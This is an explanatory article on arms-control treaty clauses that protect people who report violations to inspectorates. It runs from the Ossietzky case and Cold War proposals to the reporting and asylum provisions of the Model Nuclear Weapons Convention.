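# Treaty guarantees of asylum, protection and international channels for people who report violations

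## What a treaty guarantee for reporters would contain

A treaty guarantee for reporters is a clause in an arms-control treaty that protects people who tell an international body about a violation, usually one by their own state or employer. A reporter here is anyone who passes on such information, not necessarily a journalist. Designers of disarmament treaties have proposed these clauses since the 1950s, at first for nuclear weapons and missiles. A 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) also includes such protection. Some proposals offer little more than a safe way to send a message, while others add a legal duty to report, freedom from punishment, asylum abroad and occasionally money.

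### The Ossietzky case

After losing the First World War, Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, which barred it from having a military air force. On 12 March 1929 Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne*, published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist, on how the armed forces were evading the ban. Kreiser wrote that a coastal flying section of the airline Lufthansa was really a branch of the naval command. He also wrote that a similar unit at a Berlin airfield had moved to the other side of the field and changed its name before a member of parliament could ask about it again. Each unit had some thirty to forty aircraft, though not all of them were always in Germany.

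On 23 November 1931 the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison under the Espionage Act of 1914 for betraying military secrets. According to a later summary by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1992), a military expert had sworn that both units were disguised military establishments, so the Reichsgericht held that Kreiser's article had revealed a real secret. It reasoned that foreign armies could adjust their plans in response, and that an accusation of breaking the Treaty of Versailles could have unwelcome consequences abroad. The Reichsgericht recognised no right to denounce breaches of international law in public. A citizen who wanted the law kept had to apply to the competent German authorities, never to a foreign government.

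In practice that could mean complaining to the ministry responsible for the violation. Amelie Tscheu's *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (2026) describes a 1928 case in which the same court faulted two pacifist journalists for publishing claims about illegal army volunteers without first informing the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the defence ministry never responded to such reports. The judges thought this irrelevant because neither man had tried. In 1923 the court had also held that the Versailles Treaty bound states and not their citizens, so defendants had little in the treaty to rely on.

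Kreiser fled to France before his sentence began and published accounts of the secret trial from there. Ossietzky stayed in Germany, entered Tegel prison in May 1932 and was released under a political amnesty that December, a few weeks before Hitler took power. He later received the Nobel Peace Prize and died in a clinic on 4 May 1938 from the effects of Gestapo imprisonment.

Ossietzky's case is famous, and for that reason a little misleading. He went to the public rather than to an inspectorate. Tscheu also finds that the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of this kind of treason in only eleven cases, most of them against writers with communist ties. The Foreign Office had many investigations dropped because a trial would suggest that Germany had something to hide. The *New York Evening Post* supported that concern when it remarked in 1931 that the court had in effect confirmed the accusation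 by convicting the two men. Tscheu doubts that the few convictions deterred anyone for long. That may well be true of committed pacifist writers, but it is a weaker guide to engineers and pilots who could lose their posts, and whose knowledge an inspectorate would want most.

Sixty years later Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm, asked the German courts to reopen the case and acquit him. A Berlin court refused in July 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected her appeal on 3 December 1992. Under German procedure a mistake of law, however bad, is not by itself a ground for reopening a final judgment, so she needed new facts or evidence. She offered historians' opinions that the French army had already known of the secret air force. The BGH replied that general knowledge was not enough. Foreign governments would have had to know the exact details on which the conviction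 rested, and one of her own experts had written that the article added details to what the Allies knew. The judges declined to review the old doctrine on treason, though they called the view that an illegal secret is still a secret "not completely untenable" by the standards of its day.

The conviction stood, but the law had since changed. Tscheu (2024), in *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik*, points to section 93 of the present Criminal Code, under which a breach of agreed arms limits is not a state secret if the government is hiding it from its treaty partners. On this reading, articles like Kreiser's would no longer be punishable. Germany made this change in its own law and could reverse it. A treaty guarantee would make the same principle an obligation to other states.

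### Verification and its gaps

Verification means finding out whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. It commonly starts with declarations, in which each state lists the weapons, materials and sites the treaty covers. An inspectorate, the international body that checks compliance, compares those lists with what its staff find on the ground. Some treaties allow challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to sites where a violation is suspected. States also watch one another with their own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which negotiators call national technical means.

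These tools work best on things that are large, loud or outdoors. *Arms Control Procedure* (Barry Portnoy, 1971) divides the making of a weapon into research and development, testing, production and deployment. Seismic and atmospheric instruments detect nuclear tests from great distances, and satellites detect most deployments. Research and production happen indoors, and Portnoy repeats an argument of the time that no conceivable amount of on-site inspection could cover every building able to house them, particularly where the state runs the whole economy.

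In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Seymour Melman (1958) and a team of specialists at Columbia University examined inspection methods one by one. Declarations of existing stocks were the worst problem. Managers could forge the books or withdraw a small, steady share of output without recording it. With atomic warheads, even a small percentage of error over years of large-scale production could leave dangerous quantities unaccounted for. Aerial photography would catch an army massing for invasion but not missiles that were already well concealed. Budgets could disguise what money was spent on. Some missile guidance systems used parts that any good radio supply store stocked, so an inspector could learn nothing from the store's inventory. Inspectors had weaknesses too, as when the smell of a leather tannery kept officers from entering and inspecting the clandestine arms shop inside.

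Melman expected overlapping inspection methods to cover many of each other's gaps, and he thought a secret test of a major nuclear explosive was probably impossible. Satellites have also improved enormously since 1958, but sharper images are of limited help in detecting what happens inside a building. A government can also divide weapons production among many sites so that no single building looks like a weapons plant.

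Large secret programmes still need people. Melman put the labour in one intercontinental missile at about 400,000 hours, or 200 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, so a secret force of that size would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to build. One defector could reveal that the programme existed, and inspectors would then know where to look. Melman called asking the whole population for such information "inspection by the people".

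The argument gets weaker as the programme gets smaller. Portnoy observed that under a ban on all nuclear weapons, a small group of scientists and politicians might evade the treaty with three or four bombs in suitcases. People can also work on a weapon without knowing it. Melman conceded that people in American industry often made components without being told their purpose, so fewer people could report a violation than take part in it, perhaps far fewer.

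### The five parts of a guarantee

For an inspectorate to hear from people who know of violations, a treaty has to change what happens to them when they speak. The proposals draw on five provisions, which are easy to confuse but fail in different ways.

A **duty to report** is a legal obligation on individuals to tell the inspectorate what they know of a violation, and it overrides secrecy laws and contracts. It is meant to make reporting an act of obedience rather than disloyalty. When pollsters for Melman's study asked Americans whether they would report secret weapons work, those who said yes often gave the reason "Should obey the law of the land." Without a duty, a reporter has only conscience to set against the secrecy law. Portnoy was sceptical that a duty would work, because he thought people whose government gives them contradictory orders will usually do nothing, especially if changed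 circumstances seem to justify the violation.

**Immunity.** The treaty would ban punishing anyone, in court or at work, for reporting a violation. This ban would have covered Ossietzky if he had gone to an inspectorate. Without it, a reporter can go to prison for telling the truth. But the state that must honour the ban is the one the reporter has exposed, and a government willing to break a disarmament treaty in secret may also break this clause or prosecute the reporter on another charge.

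A treaty guarantee would need a secure channel that delivers the report without identifying the sender. Otherwise, the remaining provisions would protect a person whose report never arrived or whom the police had already identified. Melman proposed using the ordinary post and having inspectors constantly mail test letters from all over a country to their own published address. A missing or opened letter would be a warning. This is a clever way to detect tampering, but it does less to protect the sender, since police can watch a postbox without touching the mail.

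**Asylum with resettlement.** Asylum is protection that a state gives on its territory to a person in danger in their own country. Non-refoulement, the rule that a state may not send a person back to a place where they face persecution, prevents removal but does not by itself give anyone a permanent home. Resettlement is permanent relocation to another country with legal status and support, and the guarantee would extend it to the reporter's family. This would put reporters beyond the reach of the government they have exposed. Without it, they depend on that government's good faith or on getting out unaided, as Kreiser did.

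An inspectorate has no territory, so a member state has to agree to take the reporter in. Melman wanted protection to be automatic, with help in moving between countries and, where necessary, temporary security on the spot. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could protect a reporter's right to travel against a hostile government. This objection is serious because non-refoulement and ordinary asylum mainly protect people who have already left their country.

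**Reward.** Money or some other benefit can make up for the career a reporter gives up, and may persuade people who would not report on principle alone. Without it, the system relies on people willing to bear that loss, which might be enough because an inspectorate needs so few reports. A reward is probably the easiest of the five to do without, and it gives people the clearest motive to invent a violation. Portnoy also doubted that anyone could deliver it inside a hostile state.

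Some of these provisions work badly without others. A duty to report without immunity requires people to incriminate themselves. A promise of asylum without a secure channel mainly helps people who can already reach a border, who may not have the best information.

### Three views of what a treaty should promise

Supporters of the full guarantee want immunity, a secure channel and asylum in the same clause, often with a duty to report and sometimes with a reward. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, included such a clause in their Cold War plan for world law. Supporters argue that people deciding whether to report will think about the worst that could happen to them and their families, and that a partial guarantee would still leave them exposed to it.

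Others would settle for a protected channel, and Portnoy comes close to this position. He thought schemes like walk-in offices granting asylum intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary, and probably more than states would accept. In his view, tested mail would be enough for communication, and willingness to report would have to come from persuading people that the treaty served their own interests and their country's. A channel requires much less of governments, but reporters' protection then depends almost entirely on anonymity, which is hard to keep when only a dozen people knew the reported fact.

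Governments have mostly wanted neither. The most persistent criticism Portnoy records is that no major power is prepared to let its citizens decide for themselves when disloyalty is required. In practice, mistaken or malicious reports could also flood the inspectorate and slow its response to accurate ones, and a run of ambiguous reports could cause one international crisis after another until the treaty lost its value.

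Part of this disagreement is about loyalty, and evidence will not settle it. The rest depends on whether insiders would come forward, whether asylum could reach them, how many reports would be false, and what governments will sign. Melman conceded that if Soviet citizens continued to fear serious reprisal for dissent, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectorate's own monitoring. Inspectors working alone are also likely to miss the most in a closed state of that sort.

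## Cold War proposals to protect people who report disarmament violations

Most of the ideas behind such a guarantee date from the late 1950s and early 1960s. Portnoy credits Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn, who wrote for the RAND Corporation, with independently proposing that ordinary people should report violations to an international authority. Other writers added asylum, rewards and a ban on punishment. They mostly had in mind general and complete disarmament, under which every state would give up nearly all its weapons. A government that secretly kept or built a few hundred missiles could then threaten everyone else, because other states would have nothing to respond with.

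### A clause in a plan for world law

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote the fullest legal version in *World Peace through World Law* (1958), a proposed rewriting of the UN Charter. A revised second edition followed in 1960, and an enlarged third, subtitled *Two Alternative Plans*, in 1966. Portnoy cites the clause from page 267 of the 1960 edition.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, revived the idea after the Cold War. His *Societal Verification* (1993) quotes two provisions from Clark and Sohn. The first requires anyone with information about a violation to "immediately report all such information" to a United Nations Inspection Service, and requires the General Assembly to make regulations for rewarding these people and granting asylum to them and their families. The second forbids any nation to penalise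 a person or organisation, directly or indirectly, for supplying the United Nations with such information.

The duty to report falls on every person, so a machinist, a bank clerk and a cabinet minister would all have to report what they knew. It covers breaches of both the annex and later UN disarmament laws. The ban on penalties extends to organisations, so the state could not close a trade union or a university for making a report. The word "indirectly" presumably covers demotions, cancelled passports and reprisals against relatives.

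Clark and Sohn also left several questions open. Their clause forbids only nations from imposing penalties, so a private employer could perhaps dismiss someone for reporting, as long as the state had not prompted it. The protection covers information about a violation, and it is unclear whether an engineer who reported in good faith but was wrong would qualify. Asylum depends on regulations that the Assembly would still have to write, including which country would take a family and how the family would get there. The clause names a recipient for reports but provides no secure way to reach it.

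Clark and Sohn could leave so much to later regulations because they also proposed an authority to write and enforce them. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes this authority as a minimal world government, confined to abolishing war. The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, which would pass binding laws on peace and disarmament. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council, and no state would have a veto. All states would disband their armed forces in steps over ten years, until only a World Peace Force remained. A board of five mediators and a tribunal of fifteen would handle political disputes that the International Court of Justice could not. World courts would try individuals who broke the new laws, including heads of government.

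Much of the clause depends on the Clark–Sohn plan's system of world law and courts. An ordinary treaty binds states, as the Reichsgericht held about the Treaty of Versailles in 1923, so it cannot by itself oblige a machinist to report a violation. UN law under the plan would bind the machinist directly. Without it, each state has to write the duty to report into its own law, and a state planning a violation can draft that law badly or repeal it. The plan would also help enforce immunity, because an official who jailed someone for reporting a violation might end up before a world court. With only an ordinary treaty, that person would have to appeal to the courts of the state they had accused, while other governments protested or threatened to leave the treaty.

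Countries could offer asylum and rewards without changing the UN Charter. A few willing countries could agree to admit people who report violations, along with their families, and the treaty's members could pay into a fund for rewards.

Under the plan, people who reported violations would have been in most danger during the ten years of disarmament, when their governments still had armies and weapons to hide and the new courts and peace force were at their weakest. By the time these institutions could protect people reliably, the largest arsenals were supposed to be gone. A promise of asylum that states could honour from the first day would have partly filled this gap, but Clark and Sohn left any such promise to the Assembly.

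Rotblat thought the clause stood a better chance in a treaty that abolished only nuclear weapons, with the duty to report written into each country's own laws. He still expected states to surrender a good deal of sovereignty and wanted a United Nations strong enough to enforce the peace, so he had not really separated the clause from the thinking behind it. National law is a workable substitute for world law only where courts are independent of the government.

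Van Slyck's *Peace* (1963), a study guide for discussion groups with a preface by Senator Hubert Humphrey, included the plan's proposals on disarmament and on the powers of a world authority. Baratta says the book contributed substantially to the disarmament movement of those years, but concedes that the movement failed.

### Looking for violations in people

Bohn approached the problem through inspection rather than law. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) outlines a way for an agency to look for violations "in people, not in places". Inspectors would supplement physical inspection by concentrating on people at various levels who knew of a violation. The approach was attractive because it could reveal a wider range of activities. A seismometer detects little besides explosions, whereas somebody in a ministry or a factory may know about a hidden stockpile, a research programme or an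 order to prepare for war.

To obtain this knowledge, Bohn wanted the agreement to require every member government to pass laws making it a crime to break the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the control agency. Each government would also have to publicise these laws. In the passage that Rotblat quotes, Bohn adds that failure to do so should count as "a major violation of the control treaty".

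The publicity rule is clever because compliance is much easier to check than whether a country is hiding missiles. Foreign diplomats could read the newspapers to see whether a government was telling its people to report hidden missiles. A government preparing to cheat would have to publicize the reporting law to the very people it needed to keep quiet, or else commit an obvious violation before it had built anything. However, it could publicize the law and have the police privately threaten anyone who might report, and the rule would probably miss this intimidation.

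Making concealment a crime gives people who have already concealed a violation a new reason to stay silent, unless the law forgives those who come forward late. An engineer who works on a forbidden guidance system for six months before deciding to speak, for example, has by then committed both of Bohn's crimes. The people who know the most are also likely to be the most deeply implicated. Bohn approved of financial and other rewards, but a reward is little use to someone facing prosecution.

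According to Portnoy, Bohn suggested telephone offices throughout the participating countries, so that people could report anonymously even if the police were tapping the lines. A tap would record the message but not necessarily the caller's name. Portnoy also mentions a 1963 suggestion that the authority question leading scientists and engineers at regular intervals. This fits Bohn's approach fairly well, because if everyone in a laboratory is interviewed each year, a person can report a violation without visiting an office or making a telephone call that colleagues might notice.

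Domestic criminal law works best against violations that the government does not want. Melman took seriously the possibility that a group including senior officers might start building missiles on its own because it thought the politicians had left the country open to attack. But E. J. Gumbel, who wrote the chapter on Weimar Germany in Melman's study, judged that extensive illegal production requires the complicity of a government or part of one. If the government is complicit, the prosecutor who should enforce Bohn's law may well work for the violator.

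### The workforce behind a secret missile force

Melman gave the most practical reason for thinking that reporting could succeed, which was the number of people secret rearmament would require. He estimated from costs that a force of 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to build. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make in quantity, excluding the warhead and development, and an hour of labour cost about $5 including overheads, so each missile would take about 400,000 hours. He expected the project to last about two years, because production could probably not go faster and people who rearmed in secret for fear of an attack would want as little delay as possible. The work would therefore occupy the equivalent of 20,000 to 40,000 people full time.

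This number matters because a single report could expose the programme. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who understood the work had one chance in ten thousand of reporting it, and that each decided independently. With 20,000 such people, the chance that at least one would report is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. With 200 people, it falls to about 2 per cent. The argument depends heavily on how many people understand what they are making, and Melman's total is a poor measure of that. It includes the labour behind raw materials, components and power, so it counts steelworkers who do not know that their steel is for a missile. Melman noted that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed many workers who did not know the purpose of their work.

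The study also contains a case that should have worried Melman more. In Palestine under British rule, a Jewish underground army ran a network of secret arms workshops, some with over a hundred workers. The British searched houses under curfew and inspected roads, airports and seaports, but found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms the underground made or brought in. Melman interviewed people who had run the system and learned that the underground's leaders knew of no proven case of a British agent in their ranks.

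Most of the Jewish population supported that army, so workers were not deciding independently whether to report it. Shared loyalty can make all the workers unlikely to talk, and a larger workforce then raises the chance of a report much less than the calculation above implies. An international inspectorate might arouse less hostility than a colonial power, though a government that wanted to rearm would presumably call it a foreign intruder too.

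Melman concluded that the inspectorate would have to win public support in advance. He wanted treaties to guarantee it radio and television time and newspaper space, and its staff to take part in university life. They would present the treaty as protection against mutual extermination, and breaking it as a crime against humanity. They would also explain what to look for, such as parts made to unusual tolerances, university workshops making military components, or certain kinds of accident. A 1958 poll in six countries encouraged him to think that many people would cooperate. He expected the possibility of being reported to deter some violations.

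Melman gave less detail about how reporters would be kept safe. The treaty would make reporting a duty and automatically protect anyone who reported. Asylum seekers ordinarily have to persuade officials that they are in danger, but Melman's reporters would qualify by having reported. He did not explain how inspectors, who would be guests in the country concerned, could protect anyone from its police. He was more specific about the test letters that would check the post, and suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design suitable envelopes.

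Melman doubted that Soviet citizens would be able to help, and he accepted that any government ruling by terror could keep a weapons programme secret even if the population resented it. He hoped that repeated invitations from a resident inspectorate might eventually create a climate in which people would cooperate. This would be slow, and a weapons programme could be complete in two years.

### A million dollars and a game of hidden bombs

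The physicist Leo Szilard doubted that any treaty could list every method of cheating. In *On Disarmament*, a paper for a meeting of the Pugwash scientists' movement, Szilard (1961) proposed a treaty that did not specify how the great powers would be inspected. The United States, the Soviet Union or China could halt disarmament whenever it stopped trusting the others. Each government that valued the treaty would therefore have to convince the other two, by whatever means it chose, that it was not cheating. On this view, a government invites its citizens to report violations because it wants other countries to believe that it is complying.

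Szilard imagined the American president explaining on television that over-zealous subordinate agencies might be hiding bombs. The president would tell citizens, especially scientists and engineers, that they had a patriotic duty to look for violations and report them to an International Control Commission. Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive a million dollars, free of income tax, from the President's Contingency Fund. Recipients who wanted "a life of leisure and luxury abroad" could leave the country with their families and the money.

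He gave a different version the same year in *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a work of fiction. In Portnoy's summary, someone reporting a violation could walk into an office with their family, make a deposition and receive asylum. This order makes sense because the family is already inside when the accusation goes on record, so the government has not had time to seize them. But the office would need something like an embassy's protection from the police, and the family would still have to get from there to another country.

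According to Rotblat, the reward in this version is also a tax-free million dollars. The accused government pays it and gets it back if the information turns out to be invalid. This gives the government a reason to disprove the accusation, perhaps by letting inspectors look, though a million dollars is little compared with the value of a secret arsenal. The refund may also be hard to collect, since a reporter living abroad may have already spent the money. The suspected state also provides the money in *On Disarmament*, but Szilard did not mention repayment there.

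Szilard saw two flaws in the presidential appeal. If nobody had hidden any bombs, people would get tired of looking for them. A similar speech by the Soviet leader would also puzzle Soviet citizens, who would find it hard to believe that any subordinate agency would defy the government. After talking with Nikita Khrushchev and others in 1960, Szilard thought the Soviet government would seriously consider relying on reports from its citizens. He remained hopeful but undecided about whether it could create the conditions for such reports.

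To keep people looking, he proposed a game in which the government would appoint committees of three to seven people, and each committee would hide a real bomb or rocket. Members could lie, cheat and threaten to protect the hiding place, and they would earn a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as it stayed secret. The government would deposit a description of each hidden weapon in a sealed, numbered envelope at the Control Commission, along with similar envelopes containing blank paper. Citizens who found a bomb would receive a substantial reward for reporting it. The government would then have to identify the matching envelope to prove that the bomb belonged to the game, and a bomb with no envelope would count as a violation.

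Other countries could measure the searchers' success by opening a random sample of about fifty envelopes. If the government had deposited 1,000 and ten of the fifty described a hidden bomb, that would suggest about 200 hidden bombs, though with so small a sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90 to 310. If citizens were finding 100 a year and the committees were replacing them at the same rate, a bomb would stay hidden for about two years on average. Szilard argued that an illegal bomb would stay hidden no longer than one in the game. If hidden bombs rarely lasted more than a year or two, other countries need not fear that an agency would risk hiding one.

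The game would also help protect reporters, though Szilard did not spell this out. Someone who came across a hidden bomb could not tell whether it was part of the game, so reporting it would look patriotic either way, and the police would struggle to treat the report as treason. People who had built or hidden an illegal bomb would have much less protection, because they would know what it was. A dishonest government could also rig the measurement by assigning the game's bombs to careless committees and the illegal ones to its best people.

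Szilard went further for a country that had disarmed almost completely, proposing that foreign governments could then hire American citizens as plainclothes inspectors, who would carry badges and be immune from arrest. To make sure that none of them was working to subvert the country, the Control Commission would disclose a few names at random each year and the FBI would watch those people. This is the only explicit immunity in his chapter on inspection, and it covers only paid inspectors, so an engineer who reported an employer would have to rely on the president's speech.

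### A transmitter in every household

In a 1967 article that Portnoy cites, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung asked scientists to design a free transistor radio for every household, able to send as well as receive and tuned to the international authority's wavelength. Because every household would have one, the police could not use possession of a radio to identify people who reported violations. People could make reports without trusting the post or risking being seen at an office, and the authority could speak to them without going through state broadcasters.

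Using the transmitter would be riskier than owning it, because police with direction-finding equipment can trace a radio signal. A government could also jam the wavelength or collect the sets. Other countries would probably notice either step, much as Melman's inspectors would notice missing letters, but too late to help anyone the police had already traced.

Making reporting easier also invites more false reports. Portnoy found that Bohn and Galtung had both recognised this danger but that no advocate had tried to solve it, so he proposed a screening procedure in 1971. He also drew on Galtung in doubting that people would act on contradictory orders, a problem that having a radio in the kitchen does not solve.

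### Who offered what

None of these writers combined all five parts of a guarantee. Clark and Sohn's proposal and Melman's came closest on paper, with four parts each. Clark and Sohn had no secure channel, and Melman offered no reward. Bohn and Galtung worked on communication and seem to have given less thought to what happened to people after they reported a violation. Szilard's two versions together include most of the five parts, but he relied on patriotism and money, whereas Clark and Sohn relied on law. In the table, a dash means that the sources above mention no such provision.

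| Proposal | Duty to report | Immunity | Secure channel | Asylum with resettlement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Sohn | Legal duty on every person | No nation may penalise a reporter | A named recipient only | Asylum for reporters and families, under later regulations | Yes, under later regulations |
| Bohn | Domestic crime to conceal a violation | – | Telephone offices | – | Financial and other rewards |
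| Melman | Duty written into the treaty | General promise of protection | Post checked with test letters | Help in moving between countries | – |
| Szilard | Patriotic duty | For plainclothes inspectors only | Walk-in offices | Asylum with family, or freedom to move abroad | $1 million, tax-free |
| Galtung | – | – | Radio transmitter in every household | – | – |

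## The reporting clause in the model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons

Interest in protecting people who report violations faded along with the hope of general disarmament. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), from a Princeton University workshop, American fears of spying first pushed the idea aside. Governments were also secretly developing surveillance planes and satellites that could watch large nuclear sites without help from insiders.

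The end of the Cold War revived the idea. The main justification for huge arsenals had gone, and the United Nations looked stronger than it had for decades. It had also emerged that Iraq had carried on undeclared nuclear work for years, mostly outside the reach of routine inspections. Rotblat renamed the idea societal verification, meaning the monitoring of a treaty by citizens and professionals rather than instruments.

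### Why technical checks fall short at zero

Rotblat thought that existing technology could police a treaty that cut nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size, but not one that abolished them. For other weapons, he wrote, states generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective. But a state that kept even a few nuclear weapons after all the others had given theirs up might be able to blackmail them, so the acceptable error was very nearly zero.

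Suppose a treaty lets several states keep 300 warheads each, and one of them hides another 20. The others still have 300 each, so the extra warheads change little. After abolition, 20 hidden warheads would be the only nuclear weapons in the world.

The accounts inspectors would have to rely on are far less exact than that. When the United States published a plutonium inventory for the first fifty years of its programme, at least 2.8 tonnes was unaccounted for (Datan, Hill and colleagues, *Securing our Survival*, 2007). A warhead commonly takes three or four kilograms, so this would be enough for 700 to 900. Much of the gap probably comes from measurement error and poor records, but inspectors would struggle to prove that. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and later gave inspectors wide access. Even so, the International Atomic Energy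 Agency (IAEA) took until 2010 to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use (Mian, Patton and Glaser, *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, 2017).

Datan and colleagues also record the opposite view, that a total ban would be easier to verify than a small permitted number of warheads. This view has some merit, particularly for people reporting violations, because a technician who sees a warhead knows it is illegal under a ban but cannot tell whether it is one of the legal ones under a cap. But, as Rotblat argued, missing a warhead is far more dangerous under a ban.

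### Citizens, watchdogs and loyalty to mankind

Rotblat wanted a clause that would make reporting violations both a right and a civic duty under each member state's own law. He answered the objection about sovereignty by pointing to Britain, whose parliament had accepted that European Community law took precedence once the country signed the Treaty of Rome. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Treaty of Rome let states withhold any information whose disclosure they considered contrary to their essential security interests.

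Rotblat wanted organisations of scientists and engineers to act as watchdogs, so that detection would not depend only on people who happened to come across a violation. They would keep a register of specialists and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for laboratories that hired more young scientists than their stated projects needed, or bought unusual amounts of certain equipment. Much of this could be done from public information, without breaking secrecy laws. Rotblat thought it could be done without appearing to spy on colleagues, which is optimistic, since scientists also stop publishing when they fall ill or become managers.

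Rotblat recognised that legal permission would not remove the stigma of informing on one's own side. He argued that people already belong to larger and larger groups, from family to profession to nation, and that the larger groups claim loyalty because they offer greater security. Since nuclear war threatened the whole species, he reasoned, people now needed "loyalty to mankind" as well. He listed the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu and the Rosenbergs among those whom states had punished for putting humanity first. The Rosenbergs are an awkward example, because an American court had convicted them of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and governments fear that they will be unable to tell a loyal citizen of the world from a rival's spy.

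He was wary of paying people to report because he thought they should generally do so out of moral obligation, and that cash could encourage false reports. But he accepted that a reporter should recover expenses and that a reward might sometimes help.

### Who wrote the model treaty

Rotblat suggested testing the idea by putting a reporting clause into every treaty negotiated from then on. Private citizens wrote the most detailed version for the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. They began after the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states had an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy brought together lawyers, doctors, scientists and others to draft the convention, working with international associations of lawyers, physicians and engineers. Peter Weiss, one of the drafters, describes in *Taking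 the Law Seriously* (Weiss, 2011) how they wanted to show that a treaty was feasible, and how some of them played sceptics in sessions that could become heated.

The drafters finished the model treaty in April 1997, and the United Nations circulated it that year at Costa Rica's request. Ten years later, Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version, which is annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives* (2008, document A/62/650). The two countries' ambassadors called it a work in progress and did not expect a real treaty to copy it exactly. In December 2010, the General Assembly voted 133 to 28, with 23 abstentions, for a resolution calling for immediate negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention, but governments never negotiated the model.

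### The duty to report and the promise of confidentiality

Article VII deals with the rights and obligations of persons. Its first three paragraphs cover the trial of people accused of breaking the treaty, and the other ten concern reporting.

Paragraph 4 requires persons to report any violation to the Agency, the inspectorate that the treaty would create. This duty takes precedence over national security laws and employment contracts. "Persons" includes companies and other legal entities, so both a contractor and its engineers would have to report. The treaty provides no obvious penalty for silence, since failing to report is not among the crimes for which Article I holds individuals responsible. This gives people who have already kept quiet no new reason to stay silent, whereas Bohn's plan to make concealment a crime would. Article VI requires states to publicise the treaty's requirements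 and include them in the training of relevant staff.

Some critics compared societal verification to "Big Brother", with citizens watching one another and the state watching everyone. Datan and colleagues reply that it is by definition different, because it aims at openness and trust. That definition does not settle the matter, since a duty that falls on everyone does ask people to watch their colleagues. However, they would report to an international body about a narrow class of weapons, which is very different from reporting neighbours to the secret police. The drafters take more seriously the objection that greater openness could spread knowledge of how to build a bomb. People who report violations may well send drawings to make their reports credible.

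Under paragraph 5, the Agency must keep reports confidential until someone files formal charges, except where an investigation requires disclosure. The whole paragraph is in square brackets, which mark text that not all the drafters agreed on or that suggests an alternative approach. Article V makes information from the verification system available to all member states, and the treaty's definition of verification includes reporting. If negotiators dropped paragraph 5, an accused government could therefore argue that it was entitled to read the report about itself. Even if they kept it, confidentiality may end when charges are filed, just as the government starts looking for the source.

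Article VII also provides no secure channel. Datan and colleagues acknowledge that reporters in totalitarian states would run a high risk of punishment unless they could remain anonymous, but Rotblat wanted the inspectorate to disregard anonymous reports.

### Immunity and the final appeal

Paragraphs 6 and 7 guarantee people who report violations full civil and political rights, and forbid states to take away any right or privilege because of a report. For example, a government could not cancel someone's passport in retaliation, and probably could not revoke a security clearance. Under paragraph 8, nobody may arrest, prosecute or try an individual for giving information to the Agency or to the National Authority, the office through which each state deals with the Agency. Paragraph 8 covers suspected violations as well as known ones, so it would protect an engineer who turned out to be wrong,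 a point Clark and Sohn had left unclear.

The drafters did not agree on whether this immunity should require good faith. With that requirement, a prosecutor can allege malice, and the police may arrest the reporter to investigate. Without it, someone could invent a violation to ruin a rival and face no charge. Reporters would be safer if the Agency, rather than the accused state, had to decide whether a report was malicious.

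Immunity under paragraph 8 also depends on who receives the information. Vanunu served eighteen years in prison after telling a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. If Israel had been a party to such a treaty, paragraph 8 would have covered him only if he had gone to the Agency or the National Authority.

Paragraph 9 fills another gap in Clark and Sohn's clause, which bound only nations. It forbids employers to discriminate against employees or job applicants who have opposed a suspected violation, reported it or helped an investigation. Including applicants matters because someone who reports a violation and keeps their job may still be refused work at every other laboratory.

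Paragraph 10 allows people who report violations to appeal to the Agency against any national decision made because of information they gave the Agency. The draft leaves the time limit blank but makes the Agency's decision final. An engineer convicted of espionage for reporting to the Agency could therefore ask an international body to overrule her country's highest court.

It is hard to see how this appeal would work. The Agency would have a conference of all member states, an executive council of 44 and a technical secretariat. None of these is a court, and paragraph 10 does not specify which would hear the appeal. Every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty would have a permanent seat on the council, so if the council heard it, the government that jailed the engineer might help to judge her case. The paragraph also does not suspend her sentence while she waits for a decision.

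National courts are another obstacle. Weiss explains that treaties take effect directly in the law of France, Germany and the Netherlands but need an act of parliament in Britain, while in the United States some take effect directly and others need legislation. Article VI therefore requires each state to pass the necessary laws, including laws to protect reporters. Weiss thinks this requirement may go too far, because waiting for every legislature could delay disarmament. But national legislation seems unavoidable for paragraph 10. A British prison governor could not release someone on the word of an international agency unless Parliament had provided for it, and some countries would probably have to amend their constitutions.

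### The right of asylum

Paragraph 11 entitles people who report a violation to the Agency to protection by the Agency and all member states. If they are in danger in the member state where they live, even temporarily, they have a right of asylum in every other member state. This right goes well beyond non-refoulement.

The paragraph does not specify who decides whether a reporter is in danger. If each receiving country decides for itself, allies of the accused state may conclude that the reporter is safe at home. If the Agency decides, the accused state may have a vote. Melman had avoided this problem by making the report itself enough to qualify.

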